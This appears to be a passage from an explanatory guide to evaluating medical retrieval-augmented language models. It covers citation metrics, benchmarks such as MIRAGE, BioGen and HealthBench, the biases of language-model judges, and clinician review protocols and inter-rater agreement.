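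To test refusals, clinicians chose 45 questions outside the assistant's scope, and two models answered each. ASTRID's third score, context relevance, is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the retrieved text is relevant. Together, the three scores agreed with doctors' ratings of which answers were harmful, unhelpful or inappropriate. All the in-scope questions came from follow-up after one kind of operation, and the knowledge base was small and carefully prepared, so other clinics would need to repeat the comparison.

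*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, has a stricter rule for refusals. A system that says it doesn't know scores 1 if the documents don't contain the answer and 0 if they do. A system that answers an unanswerable question scores 0, however well its answer would otherwise have scored. Under this rule, the invented enoxaparin dose would score 0 if the hospital's corpus had no dosing table.

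### Citation precision and citation recall

Faithfulness is scored against all the retrieved passages together, but a doctor who wants to check a dose has to open a particular reference. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an answer on enoxaparin has five sentences and six citations. The first three sentences have one supporting citation each. The fourth has two citations, one of which is irrelevant. The fifth gives the dose and cites only a paper on pregnancy that doesn't support it. Four of the five sentences have support, so citation recall is 0.8. Four of the six citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 0.67. Neither figure shows that the unsupported sentence is the one giving the dose.

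Only 12 of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed assessed whether citations were correct. One of the larger tests of medical references used SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline that Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford built and described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The pipeline generates medical questions, collects each model's response and sources, splits the response into statements and uses GPT-4 to check every statement against the sources. They tested five models on 1,200 questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. On a sample that doctors had reviewed, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

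SourceCheckup measures the share of web addresses that work, the share of statements supported by at least one source in the response, and the share of responses that are fully supported, meaning every statement has support. Four of the five models made up a significant share of their web addresses. GPT-4 with web search did not, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it gave, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. On the Reddit questions, only 30% of its responses were fully supported. Gemini Pro did worst, with only 10% of its responses fully supported overall.

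These models are nearly three years old, so the figures are weak evidence of current error rates. The distinction between the two support measures is still useful, because the same set of answers scored 70% per statement but roughly 50% per response. A patient who relies on a whole response needs the second figure. SourceCheckup is also lenient in that it counts a statement as supported if any source in the response supports it, even if the reader would have to open all of them to find out which.

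One error it found resembles the enoxaparin case. A response recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send lower currents in both directions. The link worked and the topic matched, so a doctor who glanced at the reference might not have noticed the problem.

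### BioGen and ArchEHR-QA

Scores from separate studies are hard to compare because each team chooses its own questions, corpus and definition of support. In a shared task, the organisers fix all three. TREC ran such a task, BioGen, for biomedical questions in 2024 and 2025. According to NIST, the 2024 edition scored entries by the proportion of sentences with citations that supported them.

*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes the track's second edition. Fifteen teams submitted 87 runs, each a complete set of outputs from one version of a system. For the main task, systems answered 30 questions based on requests that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Each answer could have up to 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence, all from a fixed collection of 26.8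 million PubMed abstracts. Experts labelled the sentences and the cited abstracts. BioGen's "citation coverage" is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation, so it corresponds to citation recall. Its "citation support rate" corresponds to citation precision.

The organisers published full expert results for 17 runs, including their own baseline. The experts judged 80% to 100% of each run's answers acceptable, meaning that they answered the question at least partially. Citation coverage, the share of sentences with a supporting citation, ranged from 31% to 88%. The run with the lowest coverage had acceptable answers to 93% of the questions, so an evaluator who looked only at acceptability would have missed that more than two-thirds of its sentences had no supporting citation.

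Two runs from the University of Amsterdam team show why evaluators need both citation measures. The run with the smaller Llama model had a support rate of 92% and a coverage of 74%, compared with 79% and 88% for the larger model. The smaller model's citations were more often right, but it left more sentences without support. Which is better depends on whether the reader is more likely to be harmed by a misleading reference or by a sentence they can't check.

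BioGen also partly recorded severity. Experts marked inappropriate or potentially harmful sentences, which made up between 0% and 4.2% of each run's output. This rate gives a hospital information that coverage does not, but it is an average, so a run with a low rate could still have its few harmful sentences in the answers that matter most.

The organisers also scored the same runs automatically, with a Llama model as the judge. Automatic coverage and support rate were both higher than the experts' for all 17 runs. For one run, the experts found a coverage of 33% and the Llama judge found 76%. Gupta and colleagues say that the automatic citation scores align with the expert ones, but leave a detailed analysis of the correlation to later work. The two sets of scores may well rank systems similarly, but an automatic coverage of 95% does not mean that experts would find support for 95% of sentences.

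In the other 2025 BioGen task, systems had to find further papers that supported or contradicted each of 194 ready-made answer sentences. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a paper from the competition, describes this as a move from testing whether a system can cite to testing whether it can also challenge an answer. Systems scored much lower on finding contradicting papers. In the expert evaluation, the highest precision was 68% for supporting papers, counting partial support, and 8% for contradicting ones. The 8% came from the organisers' simple baseline. These figures are rough, because experts judged only 244 abstracts for ten questions. If few of those abstracts contradicted anything, even a good system would have scored low.

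ArchEHR-QA, a shared task from 2025, concerns questions about a single patient's health record. The greater danger here is that a system will misstate the notes, rather than cite a poor study. One entry avoided this by copying sentences word for word from the record into a template that a language model had drafted for the question. It scored 42% and ranked in the top ten on the core measures, ahead of the organisers' baseline, which used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Copying sentences makes an answer easy to trace, but the system can still choose the wrong sentences or leave out the one that matters. MedGenVidQA (2026), which extends medical question answering to video, lists both BioGen editions among its predecessors.

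### Correct citations that the model did not use

All of these scores compare one text with another, so they can show that a source supports a claim, but not that the model took the claim from that source. If a model gave an enoxaparin dose it had learned in training and cited the hospital's table because the two agree, its answer would still get perfect citation precision and recall.

An evaluator can test whether a model's answer comes from the source it cites by changing that source. For example, the evaluator can change a dose in a copy of a hospital's dosing table and ask the question again. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the table. If the model gives the old dose with the same citation, it was relying on its training, and the hospital can't count on the answer to change when the pharmacy revises the table. The altered copy has to be kept where no clinician can reach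 it, and the test needs many questions because a model may follow its sources on unfamiliar topics but ignore them on familiar ones.

### Wrong and conflicting sources

A model that follows its sources will also repeat bad information from them, such as the outdated guidance on beta-blockers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. The third check, which faithfulness and citation scores leave out, requires someone to look at the source's date, study design, patient population and institutional authority.

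A rule that requires only one supporting source, such as SourceCheckup's, can also give full marks to contradictory answers when the retrieved passages conflict. If the search returns both the old and new versions of the kidney dosing table, an answer with either dose gets full marks because one of the passages supports it.

Sometimes an answer should report that its sources disagree. A BioGen question asks how tonsils and adenoids are related to malocclusion, a misalignment of the teeth. The organisers' sample answer says that most studies find more malocclusion among children with enlarged tonsils, but it also cites a study that found tonsil size was not a risk factor. An answer that gave only the majority finding could be fully faithful to its sources and correctly cited, but a parent reading it would not learn that the evidence is mixed.

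Only 9 of the 157 healthcare studies evaluated how systems handle conflicting evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding this evaluation once a system reaches testing on simulated cases, using cases that experts have written or selected. Experts would first have to decide what a good answer does in each case. It should give the current advice when a guideline has been replaced, the local dose when doses differ between countries, and a description of both trials when two sound ones disagree.

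The evaluator would then run each question with only the first source, with only the second, and with both, and repeat the last run with the passages in the opposite order. The single-source runs show how far the model will follow an incorrect document, while the runs with both show whether it can choose between the sources or report the conflict. If reversing the order changes the dose, the advice a doctor gets depends on which version of the table the search ranked first.

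## Medical test sets and automatic grading of answers

An answer can be faithful to its sources and still be wrong. To measure factuality, an evaluator needs questions with known answers and a way to compare a system's answers with them. Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare because a program only has to check which letter the system chose. Free-text answers are closer to what a doctor wants, but grading them requires either a lot of expert time or an automatic method that makes errors.

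### MIRAGE

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, an early benchmark for comparing medical retrieval systems. It combines 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets, three from medical exams and two about biomedical research. The search program receives only the question, because real questions come without answer options, but the language model also receives the options. The researchers had GPT-4 reason through every question step by step, once without retrieved passages and once with 32.

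| Question set | Source | Questions | Options | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | Exams | 1,089 | 4 | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA-US | Exams | 1,273 | 4 | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| MedMCQA | Exams | 4,183 | 4 | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| PubMedQA* | Research | 500 | 3 | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ-Y/N | Research | 618 | 2 | 84.3% | 92.6% |
| Average of the five sets | | | | 73.4% | 80.0% |

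The average rose by 6.5 points, but accuracy fell on all three exam sets, so all of the gain came from the research questions. The drop on MedQA-US could be chance, but the one on MedMCQA is too large for that. PubMedQA* is PubMedQA without the research abstract that originally came with each question, which Xiong and colleagues removed so that the system had to find the evidence itself. They note that PubMed contains closely related papers for both research sets, whereas useful passages for exam questions may be hard to retrieve. PubMedQA* also left unusual room for improvement, because without retrieval GPT-4 scored well below PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model that reached 55.8%.

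The average gives each set the same weight, so the 500 questions in PubMedQA* count as much as the 4,183 in MedMCQA. If every question counted equally, retrieval would raise GPT-4's accuracy only from 74.2% to 74.6%, or 32 more correct answers out of 7,663. On the exam questions alone, GPT-4 got about 174 fewer right with retrieval than without it.

MIRAGE scores also depend on the corpus the system searches. GPT-3.5 averaged 60.7% with no documents, but only 54% to 57% when it could search StatPearls, a clinical reference work. Its scores on the exam questions changed little, while its scores on the research questions fell sharply. A hospital that added a good prescribing guide to its system could likewise see the MIRAGE score fall, even if the system became more useful to doctors.

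Later systems have done better on the exam questions. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes one that can search up to three times per question. Across four of the five MIRAGE sets, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, from 72.8% to 78.6%. Accuracy improved on all four, with the largest gain on MedQA (8.0 points). Each figure comes from a single run, but the result suggests that GPT-4's losses on exam questions are avoidable.

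MedQA can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that Darwin, a model from a company that offers AI to US clinicians, scored 100% on it. The questions have been public since 2021, so recent models may have seen them in training. If any of the official answers are wrong, a model with a perfect score has reproduced those errors.

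### What multiple choice leaves out

Suppose an exam writer turned the doctor's question about enoxaparin into a multiple-choice question that gave the patient's weight, kidney function and reason for treatment, then offered four doses. A model might choose the right dose without knowing it, either by ruling out the other three as implausible or by guessing. A system that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%. Random guessing would average about 32% across the five MIRAGE sets.

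The exam writer has also decided which facts matter. The doctor's actual question mentioned severe kidney disease but not whether the patient needs enoxaparin to treat a clot or to prevent one, and the reduced dose depends on which it is. A good system would ask, or give both doses and explain when each applies. In a multiple-choice test, it would get no credit for either response and couldn't reply that the hospital's documents don't contain the answer.

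Evaluators can measure how much a system depends on the format by altering questions it has already answered correctly. They can reorder the options, remove them, or replace the correct one with "none of the above". They can also delete the patient's kidney function from the case and check whether the system flags the omission. If accuracy falls when "none of the above" is correct, the model may have relied on recognising a familiar option, or it may avoid "none of the above" because that answer is seldom right in exams. Removing the options as well would help to separate the two explanations.

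### HealthBench

Test sets with open answers avoid these shortcuts, but some are small. Amugongo and colleagues list PubMedRS-200, with 200 questions, and ClinicalQA, with 130 open-ended questions from several specialties. A score of 80% on 130 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points, so two systems' scores would have to differ considerably for a hospital to be confident that one was better.

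HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is much larger. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a response meets.

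The score depends heavily on which conversations and criteria the evaluator includes. OpenAI compared seven models and reported that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full benchmark, while its later model o3 scored 59.8%. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%. But all seven models scored between 82% and 93% on a version that uses only criteria that at least two doctors had validated.

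Average scores can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that the best models roughly doubled their HealthBench average within a year, but performance was a third lower in the worst case. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' own tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports results from April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, and physicians' written responses 43.7. The 11-point difference between GPT-5.4's two scores suggests that the product adds something, but it doesn't show whether the cause is better evidence, different instructions or a closer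 match to the rubric.

The physicians may have scored low because their advice was worse than the models', or because they wrote short answers that left out points a colleague would take for granted. A rubric that adds up criteria usually favours the longer answer. OpenAI designed the test, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes HealthBench as one of the tools the company uses to measure its progress in health. Its models could therefore have an advantage even if they never saw a test question, because their developers and the people who wrote the scoring rules may agree on what a good answer looks like.

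Newer models have since replaced these. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, an independent composite, with a score of 58. Medical knowledge and general knowledge work each make up 25% of the score, and avoiding hallucinations on health questions makes up 10%. The rest covers long documents, software tools and reasoning. Neither the index nor HealthBench's five areas include a separate score for retrieval or citations. A model could do well on HealthBench using only what it learned in training, so a high score doesn't show that it will follow a hospital's own guidelines.

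### MedMeta

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) comes closer to testing retrieval-augmented generation, because the model has to draw a conclusion from several studies. It uses 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The model receives a meta-analysis's title and the abstracts of the studies behind it, typically about 11, and writes a conclusion. Three language-model judges then score this conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

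The researchers tested seven models under several conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the highest score, 3.17, when it had to search a collection of 25,000 abstracts. It scored 3.16 when the researchers gave it all the right abstracts, so its difficulty was in combining the evidence rather than finding it. Gemma 27B, a smaller model, scored 2.58 with the right abstracts but no more than 2.37 when it had to search. The search was probably easier than a real one, because the irrelevant abstracts were a random selection from PubMed and few of them would have closely resembled the relevant ones.

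In another condition, the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, so that a treatment that had worked was reported as having failed. All seven models then scored between 0.98 and 1.19, lower than with the title alone. Ha and colleagues conclude that the models can't recognise and reject false evidence. That is a serious weakness if the corpus contains errors, but an answer faithful to the reversed abstracts had to contradict the published conclusion.

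The absolute scores are hard to interpret. The published conclusions drew on full papers, while the models had only abstracts. To keep the task fair, Ha and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate whether each conclusion could reasonably follow from the abstracts, which left 187 of 1,463 candidates. The same model later got the highest score, possibly in part because the test set contained only tasks it had rated feasible. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

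### Scores that count matching words

Developers who have a reference answer often grade by overlap, which is fast and costs almost nothing. ROUGE, a family of scores that began as a way to evaluate summaries, counts the words or word sequences that two texts share. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. The final score usually combines the two:

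F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Patients with severe kidney disease should receive the reduced dose of enoxaparin." One system gives the same sentence with "not" added before "receive". Another writes "Lower the enoxaparin dose if renal function is very poor."

| Score | What it counts | Answer with "not" | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
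| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 0.87 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words in the same order, gaps allowed | 0.96 | 0.18 |

The first answer could cause a serious bleed if followed, but it contains all 12 words of the reference and only one extra word. The second gives the right advice but shares only three words with the reference.

BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. It uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. "Kidney" and "renal" therefore count as similar. However, adding "not" to a sentence still has little effect on the score, because almost every other word has a near-perfect match.

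Ha and colleagues measured both BERTScore and the judges' ratings. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Evidence the model received | Judges' rating (0–5) | BERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.90 | 0.850 |
| The right abstracts | 3.16 | 0.855 |
| The same abstracts with their claims reversed | 1.01 | 0.845 |

The judges' rating fell by two-thirds when the evidence was false, while BERTScore barely changed. For five of the seven models, BERTScore was slightly higher with the false abstracts than with the true ones, though the differences were within the margin of error. A developer who used only BERTScore could not tell that the system had started giving the opposite advice.

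Some scores for medical text assess facts instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) in Healthcare* (Neha, Bhati and Shukla, 2025) lists FactScore and RadGraph-F1 among the measures in clinical use. FactScore checks a text claim by claim, as faithfulness scoring does. RadGraph-F1, which works only for radiology reports, compares the findings in two reports, including whether each finding is present or absent, so it can detect a "not" that ROUGE would miss.

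### How a language-model judge grades an answer

A language-model judge can recognise both the paraphrase and the reversed advice. The evaluator writes a prompt with the question, the system's answer, instructions for the verdict and, usually, a reference answer or rubric. The judge may give a single score, decide on each criterion separately, or choose the better of two answers.

For the enoxaparin question, a rubric might give 5 points for each of the two reduced doses, 2 for the level of kidney function at which the dose changes and 1 for mentioning the bleeding risk, and subtract 10 for recommending the standard dose. An answer that included everything except the dose for preventing a clot would get 8 of 13 points. This kind of rubric lets clinicians decide in advance how serious each error is, which neither ROUGE nor an equal-weight faithfulness score allows.

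The main argument for automatic judges is that they can grade far more answers than people can. If a doctor took one minute for each of HealthBench's 48,000 criteria, grading a single model would take 800 hours, and a developer might want to test a new version every week. In MedMeta, three judges could grade all of the about 3,400 conclusions, whereas the human raters covered 80. A judge with a fixed prompt and fixed settings also applies much the same standard to every answer. This makes it useful for comparing versions of a system, although if it consistently misses a type of error, it will do so in every version.

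Judges also have known biases, and evaluators can reduce most of them.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The judge favours the answer that comes first, or the one that comes last | Run each comparison in both orders |
| Length | Longer answers score higher even if they add nothing useful | Limit the length, or compare answers of similar length |
| Own style | The judge favours text like its own | Use a judge from another developer |
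| Prompt wording | A small change in the instructions changes the scores | Test several wordings, then fix one and publish it |
| Drift | The judge's scores change over time, for example after an update | Regrade a fixed set of old answers regularly |
| Shared errors | The judge and the system hold the same false belief | Supply a reference answer that clinicians have checked |

Position bias can make one of two equally good systems look better. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time. If System A's answer always comes first, System A will appear to beat System B by 60 to 40. Running every comparison in both orders would bring the result back to 50–50.

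Errors shared by the system and the judge model are harder to detect, because the automatic results may all be consistent with each other. If a system recommends routine beta-blockers after every heart attack and the judge learned the same outdated advice in training, the judge will pass the answer unless its prompt contains the current guideline.

In the review by Zhao and colleagues, 41 of 157 healthcare studies used a language model as a judge, and only 15 of those reported any measure to control bias. Some of the other 26 may have taken precautions without describing them, but readers can't tell how far to trust their scores. Even the studies that reported a measure may not have controlled every bias.

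MedMeta shows how hard it is to fully control for bias when models act as judges. Ha and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B, to reduce the influence of any one of them. But o4-mini was also among the models under test, so it graded its own conclusions, and the other two judges each graded smaller models from their own families. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini got the two highest scores with retrieval. They may well have been the best models, but averaging the scores couldn't rule out that the judges favoured familiar writing.

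### How closely judges agree with people

Comparing a judge with human experts shows whether these problems matter in practice. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on HealthBench about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but its significance depends on how much the doctors agreed. If doctors often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, a judge can match their level of agreement and still be wrong often enough to matter.

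For MedMeta, nine people graded conclusions from two models, Gemma and MedGemma, on a sample of 20 meta-analyses. They were three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth, with about two years' experience on average, though Ha and colleagues call them medical experts. The correlation between their scores and the judges' ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

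Correlation doesn't show whether scores agree. If a judge gave every answer one point more than the human raters did, the correlation would still be 1. Ha and colleagues therefore examined the differences between the two sets of scores. On average, the human scores were 0.10 to 0.31 points higher than the judges'. The differences were much larger for individual conclusions. When Gemma had the right abstracts, 95% of human scores were expected to fall between 1.42 points below the judges' score and 2.04 points above it. The best and worst of the seven models in that condition differed by only 0.61 points.

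Much of this disagreement cancels out in an average over 81 conclusions, so the panel could still detect moderate differences between models, but a systematic bias would remain. Ha and colleagues call the bias negligible because none of the average differences was statistically significant, but 20 conclusions are too few to rule out a substantial one. For Gemma with the right abstracts, the data are compatible with a true average difference of up to about 0.7 points. Because the human raters saw no answers from Gemini, o4-mini or Qwen, their grades cannot show whether the judges favoured related models.

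Agreement between automatic judges and experts also varies with the task. The Llama judge in the BioGen competition, for example, consistently rated answers more favorably than the experts did. A hospital that wants to use a judge for dosing questions therefore has to compare it with pharmacists or doctors on those questions, since good agreement on research conclusions or general health advice may not extend to dosing.

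### Correcting a pass rate

If clinicians grade some of the same answers as the judge, the evaluator can correct the judge's overall result. Suppose the clinicians' grades show that the judge passes 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. The pass rate it reports is a mixture of the two:

Observed pass rate = 0.95 × share of good answers + 0.40 × share of bad answers

Since the shares of good and bad answers add up to 1, the evaluator can solve for the share of good ones:

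True pass rate = (observed pass rate − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40)

For an observed pass rate of 85%, the result is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The judge is less accurate than the small correction suggests, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of 100 answers, about 82 are good and 18 are bad. The judge wrongly fails 4 of the good ones and passes 7 of the bad ones, so 85 pass. Correcting the total doesn't identify the 7 bad answers among those 85, and any of them could contain a dangerous dose. With this judge, even a system whose answers were all bad would have a pass rate of 40%.

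Lenient judging also makes systems look more alike. If a second system had an observed pass rate of 75%, its true rate would be about 64%. It would differ from the first system by 18 points, but the observed difference would be only 10.

This comparison works only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems. Suppose the second system writes in the judge's own style, and the judge passes 60% of that system's bad answers, compared with 40% of the first system's. If both systems had an observed pass rate of 85%, the first would have a true rate of 82% and the second only 71%. The evaluator would miss this difference unless clinicians had graded answers from each system separately.

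The corrected figure is also less certain when clinicians have graded few bad answers. If the 40% came from 20 bad answers, of which the judge passed 8, the real share of bad answers it passes could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%. The true pass rate could then be between 71% and 86%, even if the other figures were exact. A random sample of 100 answers from this system would contain only about 18 bad ones, so clinicians would need to grade several hundred answers to estimate well how often the judge passes bad ones.

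Evaluators can reduce the work of manual grading by checking a larger share of the answers that the automatic judge marked as failing, where most of the bad ones are, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They still need to grade some of the answers that passed, because those contain the errors the judge missed.

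## How clinicians review answers

Evaluators use clinicians' grades to correct an automatic judge, but clinicians also disagree with one another. One pharmacist may pass an answer about enoxaparin that another fails for leaving out the dose for preventing clots. Of the 157 healthcare studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, people assessed the output in 94, and only 26 of those reported how far the reviewers agreed. Readers of the other 68 can't tell whether a measured difference between two systems comes from the systems or the reviewers.

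### The steps of a review

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies and uses them to develop a protocol called QUEST, which stands for quality, understanding, expression, safety and trust. These five principles contain 17 dimensions, such as accuracy, currency, empathy and harm, and a team picks the ones that suit its task. The team also writes down in advance what the system is for, who will use it and what result would count as success.

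The team then samples questions. Those that clinicians have asked are usually better than invented ones, which tend to be unrealistically clear and complete. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* used questions from daily practice at 10 European radiotherapy centres, but no patient data, so it could not cover the many questions that depend on a patient's record. A random sample of a hospital's questions gives a fair estimate of average quality but may include few about patients with kidney failure. The team can add more of those questions and give each one less weight in the average.

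QUEST recommends at least 130 samples for clinical decision support and 100 for uses such as patient education. Tam and colleagues based these numbers on the upper range of sample sizes in earlier studies, so the numbers reflect past practice more than the precision a hospital needs. If reviewers found no harmful answers among 130, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 2.3%.

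For clinical uses, QUEST recommends six reviewers whose backgrounds match those of the intended users. Few studies have panels like this. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, examined 71 studies and found that 51 used only clinicians from a single specialty, usually five or fewer. In some of them, clinicians rated how easily patients would understand an answer, which patients could have judged better. Cost is one reason panels stay small. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, senior doctors in Rwanda received about $9 for each answer they assessed, so assessing all 506 answers once would cost about $4,600.

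The rubric has to define each dimension and describe each score. If reviewers are only told to rate accuracy from 1 to 5, each has to decide what a 3 means. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, and that five studies did not define their criteria. Only two studies relied solely on a validated instrument. A hospital testing a retrieval system would also need to add to QUEST, because none of its 17 dimensions covers whether the retrieved passages support the answer.

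Reviewers need to practise with the rubric before they start. In QUEST's worked example, an emergency department gives its reviewers two hours of training and has them rate ten outputs. They discuss where their ratings differ, and the team revises the instructions before the main round.

Blinding means that reviewers don't know which system wrote an answer. Of the 142 studies in the review by Tam and colleagues, only 41 reported blinding and 20 reported that reviewers knew the source, while nearly all the rest gave no information. Blinding is harder with retrieval-augmented generation because a list of references may reveal which answers used retrieval. Researchers can remove the list, but reviewers then need a separate round to assess the citations.

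Each reviewer then rates the answers alone. If each reviewer rates every system's answer to the same question, in random order, a strict reviewer will be equally strict with all the systems. In *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, the surgeons who rated the answers knew which model had written each one and had no calibration session beforehand. This may help explain why their agreement was 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is too low to support a comparison of the two models.

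The last step is to settle disagreements, but the team should calculate agreement first. Reviewers can discuss disputed answers or refer them to a senior colleague. Under QUEST, the team also revises the instructions, retrains the reviewers and repeats the rating until agreement is good enough, for example a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Each round should use new answers, since reviewers who have discussed an answer may agree the second time only because they remember the discussion.

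More training for reviewers may not remove most of their disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases that at least two doctors had graded, and the doctors split on 22.5% of them. Differences in individual doctors' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Adding missing patient details to the questions should therefore help more than replacing strict reviewers. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the cause of most of it is unknown.

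### QUEST in use

Several orthopaedic and sports medicine studies adopted QUEST in 2026, each in a different form. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* had five experts rate answers about bone stress injuries on seven dimensions. *Four general‐purpose large language models* had three knee surgeons rate 80 answers on 13 dimensions. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, three physiotherapists gave one score for each of the five principles. *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* used four reviewers and converted all their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. None of these four studies had the six reviewers that Tam and colleagues recommend for clinical uses. Because each study applied QUEST differently, their scores can't be compared.

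The way a study combines ratings can also hide a dangerous answer. The knee study averaged all 13 dimensions into a final score, so an answer that got the worst mark for harm from all three surgeons and full marks for everything else would still score 4.7 out of 5. The physiotherapy study took the median of three ratings, so if one reviewer saw a serious danger and gave a 1 while the other two gave a 5, the answer would score 5. A hospital would do better to report harm separately and have someone examine every answer that any reviewer marked as harmful.

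Researchers have also applied QUEST to patients' ratings and used it as a checklist for study design. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* asked patients whether answers were satisfying, understandable, trustworthy and reassuring. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, compares its design with QUEST. It acknowledges that it did not assess communication style and considered harm only indirectly, through the correctness of the answers.

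Tam and colleagues acknowledge that QUEST's dimensions may not suit every use and that institutions may lack the staff to follow the protocol. They leave the link between ratings and patient outcomes to future work. Yang and colleagues doubt more generally that any universal standard can work, because clinical and public health studies have different requirements for an answer. For example, clinical studies more often checked agreement with guidelines, while public health studies more often checked whether readers could understand the text. QUEST accommodates these differences by letting each team choose its dimensions, but this makes results harder to compare.

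### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Reviewer B: safe | Reviewer B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Reviewer A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each called 90% of answers safe at random would also agree most of the time. They would both say "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both say "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

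Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far reviewers' agreement exceeds chance. If two clinicians give the same safety rating to 90% of answers and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each clinician had called half of the answers safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

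Some statisticians regard this sensitivity as a flaw. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that kappa becomes misleadingly low once more than about 60% of cases fall into one category, and that an alternative, AC1, is more stable. For the 100 answers above, AC1 is 0.88. However, the two reviewers flagged 15 answers between them and agreed on only 5. For a hospital that wants to find unsafe answers, the low kappa is a more useful warning than AC1, and the full table is more useful than either.

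The same gap between percent agreement and kappa appears in real reviews. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers from five language models. Pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model, but the average kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66. The gap was largest for two small models that answered correctly less than 17% of the time and were most often rated "incorrect".

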